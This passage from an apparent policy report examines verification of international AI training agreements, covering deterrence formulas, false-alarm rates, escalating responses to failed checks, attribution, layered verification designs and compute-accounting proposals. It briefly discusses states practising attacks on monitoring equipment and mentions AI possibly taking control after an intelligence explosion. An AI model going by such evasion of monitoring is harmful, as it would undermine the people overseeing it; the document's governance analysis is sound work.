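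The deterrence factor applies only when a party cheats. A party that cheats in 1% of its runs can be exposed in at most 1% of them, however good the protocol. If a party complies with an agreement for nine years, that is little evidence of whether the verifier would have caught a violation in any of those years.

Cankaya applies the idea to AI agreements. A state has no reason to cheat if

p · C > G

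where p is the probability of detection, C is the cost of getting caught and G is the expected gain. The earlier deterrence calculation was less strict because it assumed that a state loses its gain if the other side discovers the violation. With p at 79%, that calculation requires a penalty of at least 0.27G. If the state keeps its gain even after discovery, the penalty has to be at least 1.27G, almost five times as large.

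The figure that applies depends mostly on timing. If inspectors find the hidden site during a training run, they may be able to stop it before the state has a useful model. If they arrive a month after the run ends, the state may have copied the weights elsewhere, and only the penalty can make it regret cheating. An agreement can therefore work with milder penalties if inspectors detect violations early.

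Deterrence depends on a state's own estimate of p, which could be lower than the verifier's. Cankaya warns that a state could build a replica of the monitoring equipment and practise on it in secret until an attack worked reliably. But the state couldn't learn from this practice which records would be drawn at random or which of its engineers would talk.

The calculation also assumes that the state cares whether it is discovered. A government willing to break the agreement openly could expel the inspectors and start training. The monitoring would then warn the other side but not prevent the training.

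### Most alarms would be false

Suppose the verifier checks 50 declared sites every week and an honest site fails 1% of the checks by accident. That would cause 26 false alarms a year. If a real violation triggers an alarm once in ten years, only about one alarm in 260 is real. Now suppose that each follow-up test clears 95% of the false alarms, but also clears 5% of the real ones by mistake:

| Follow-up tests | False alarms left per year | Chance that a remaining alarm is real |
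|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 0.4% |
| One | 1.3 | 7% |
| Two | 0.065 | 58% |
| Three | 0.003 | 96% |

After three tests, an accusation would probably be right, but the verifier would have missed 14% of the real violations. These figures assume the tests' errors are independent. Running the same faulty software three times would give the same wrong answer, so the tests should rely on different kinds of evidence, such as a rerun on other hardware, a power recording and an interview with the operators.

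Without an agreed procedure for handling anomalies, a cheat could blame any of them on a malfunction. Cankaya also warns that the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every software fault as a deliberate violation, and cites the overconfident claims about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a reason not to escalate on ambiguous evidence.

### What to do about a failed check

For inconclusive evidence, Baker and colleagues list responses that become steadily more costly:

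1. The verifier asks for an explanation. A permanent commission of experts from both sides could deal with such requests, as in earlier arms control agreements.
2. It investigates the suspicious site or activity more closely, with larger samples and more interviews.
3. It uses methods that the agreement doesn't normally allow. The automated tests might report more than a yes or no, or people might read the prover's records, starting with its own employees.
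4. It demands that the prover switch off some or all of its AI chips during the investigation.
5. The other parties impose part of a penalty, or threaten to, although the evidence is still inconclusive.

The third step could expose secrets, because even a few kilobytes might contain an algorithm or some training data. The fourth is expensive. If a chip-hour is worth $2, a week's pause at a site with 100,000 chips costs about $34 million, and pausing a site of that size for every false alarm in the example would cost nearly $900 million a year. A pause also affects only the chips the verifier knows about, so if the verifier suspects a hidden site, switching off the declared ones would mostly harm their customers.

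Partial penalties are meant for a state that commits many small violations, each of which it can explain away. If five unexplained anomalies each have an independent 30% chance of being deliberate, the chance that at least one was deliberate is 83%, even though the verifier can't tell which. But a single software fault could have caused all five, so investigators would have to rule that out before combining the probabilities this way.

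The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September could be a starting point for handling failed checks. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that the proposed notifications concern incidents that threaten national security. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) mentions a formal dialogue alongside the channel. A commission that handled failed checks would also need technical staff and access to the monitoring records.

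### Who did it, and who can prove it

Even if investigators are sure that somebody trained a forbidden model on a company's chips, they may not know who was responsible. A customer could have rented the chips under false pretences, the company could have helped, or the government could have ordered it. Baker and colleagues suggest making cloud companies and host governments report any violations they find. They should normally notice a violation before a foreign verifier does, so a failure to report it would suggest that they were involved.

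This seems reasonable for a large training run, which a company would find hard to overlook. It works less well for a small fine-tuning job that an honest company might miss. A government could also order the training and then report the company when it expected an inspection, so a last-minute report is weak evidence of the government's innocence.

A verifier that catches cheating also has to convince other countries that it happened. In the original covert-adversary protocols, an honest party could catch a cheat but couldn't prove it to anyone else, which *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015) describes as a drawback. The cryptographers Asharov and Orlandi extended the model in 2012 so that the honest party could produce a proof of cheating that any third party can check.

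Something similar is possible for part of the imaginary agreement. Suppose the prover signs a statement that certain traffic was a reply from model M and later supplies the matching traffic. If an exact rerun of M gives a different reply, any country trusted with the records and the model can repeat the test. Bad faith is harder to prove if the prover says it lost the traffic in a disk failure. The agreement could require backup copies and treat repeated losses as violations. For a hidden site, the evidence might come from a spy or an intercepted message, which no cryptographic method can turn into a public proof.

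Once the parties confirm a violation, they have to decide how to respond. Baker and colleagues list options that include sanctions, export controls, cutting the violator off from shared AI benefits, abandoning the limits themselves, and cyber or military attacks. Most of these would hurt the countries that used them as well as the violator. Abandoning the limits would also restart the race that the agreement was meant to prevent. A penalty that countries are reluctant to impose deters less than its size suggests, so C in the formula should be the penalty that the violator expects.

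### Six layers and five families

Baker and colleagues want several independent ways to do all four of the verifier's tasks. They describe six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own:

- security features built into AI chips
- network taps
- sensors such as power meters, combined with reruns
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

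The design covers only work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. Sampled recomputation of inference belongs mainly to the third layer. The last three layers could give some assurance with little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

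In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack and colleagues sort the agreements states might want into five families: sharing knowledge, sharing resources, pooling resources for a common goal, preparing for emergencies, and regulating AI. They consider the first three largely verifiable today, although a state that shares chips or knowledge must accept some risk of misuse. They think rules about computation in data centres, which would include the imaginary agreement, are unverifiable today but would be verifiable after five years of serious effort. They expect verification of detailed rules for AI weapons to still be limited after those five years.

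Harack and colleagues also say that monitoring devices outside the chips might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and deploy. This is consistent with the five-year estimate if the rest of the work takes longer. The parties would also have to build a neutral data centre for running the tests, inspect the monitored sites and agree on the rules. Cankaya presents deployment of the whole system within weeks or months as a design goal, not a forecast.

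The two designs also differ on which evidence to rely on. Harack and colleagues think the security features in chips already on sale might be usable quickly. Baker and colleagues doubt that those features would withstand attacks by a capable state, citing Intel's report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of the technology. That record supports their doubts, at least for an agreement between rivals. Baker and colleagues also count interviews and whistleblower programmes as full layers of verification, whereas Harack and colleagues consider methods based on people less suitable as an agreement's main support. However, an agreement might have little besides those methods to rely on until the technical layers are ready.

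Shih and colleagues' November 2026 paper on cooperation between the United States and China groups the methods as oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based, and treats them as complementary. Proofs of inference would presumably belong to the proof-based group. The paper does not estimate when they will be ready, but it describes the methods as varying in maturity and calls for more research, testing and discussion with governments and industry.

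### Accounting for a company's computing

The AI Futures Project has proposed something that a single country could start with. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want AI companies to publish how they use their computing power, perhaps every two weeks:

1. The company logs all its work in chip-hours. For each piece of inference, the log includes the user, the type of chip, the time, the model and whether the result feeds into training.
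2. AI tools and people classify the work, mainly by whether it helps to make AI more capable. The company also estimates how much of its computing was idle.
3. The company publishes the totals, the likely errors and descriptions of a random sample of the projects it classified as unrelated to capabilities.
4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

In an example disclosure, 66% of the computing goes towards developing more capable AI, including 2% that serves customers but also supplies training data. Under a limit, the 66% falls to 20%, while the share that only serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. A company under such a limit might disguise research as customer service. Rerunning sampled requests would show whether the declared model produced the replies and how much computing they needed, but not whether the customers were real. The logs also omit transcripts for customers whose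 text the company has promised not to keep, so a verifier couldn't rerun those requests later without some special arrangement.

Dean and Larsen consider the basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, because a limit would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They argue that additional measures could keep the error to about 6% even then. If this means 6% of a company's total computing, a company that reported using 15% for capabilities research might really be using 21%, which would still be a large cut from 66%.

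The same error would be far too large for a strict ban on training. A company with 100,000 H100s could hide the work of 6,000 of them, enough to perform 10²⁴ FLOP in less than five days. Cankaya doubts that totals can expose covert development and wants evidence that identifies every run of a model. The disagreement is partly about purpose. An approximate total may be enough for an agreement meant to slow a company's research, but inspectors can't enforce a ban on a particular training run unless they can detect that run.

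On the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) introduce the proposal and roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion (a period in which AI rapidly improves itself) by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent AI from taking control, and want governments to use the delay to set up a more lasting agreement.

### Limit the computing or the model?

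The importance of inference checks also depends on which limit a country chooses. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), by forum users elifland and romeo, considers a deployment lag as the alternative to a cap. A lag would let companies use only models of at least a certain age for AI research. The article rates caps as about as good as lags or slightly better, and suggests combining them if politics allows. The article is a response to Evan Hubinger, who prefers to block the internal use of new models.

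A cap limits how much computing goes into research, so an auditor mainly needs reliable totals. Checking a lag requires knowing which model did the work, which a proof of inference can show. If the register recorded when each model was finished, the auditor could check sampled internal requests against it. The auditor would still need capacity accounting to find requests the company left out of its log.

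Lifland raises a problem with the imaginary agreement's first rule, which restricts training runs but not research into better training methods. If companies kept improving their methods during a delay, the first training run afterward could produce a sudden jump in ability. Rivals might also steal the methods before they are used. Lifland therefore wants to slow the research too, which would require checking what companies use approved models for as well as which models they run.

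Countries can start with an incomplete system. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends building one with the legal powers and precedents to close its gaps quickly once governments want to. Lifland and colleagues suggest starting with domestic rules and extending them to other countries later. China would have little reason to trust an American auditor's report on an American company, but the logs behind that report would contain many of the records a Chinese verifier would later need to sample.
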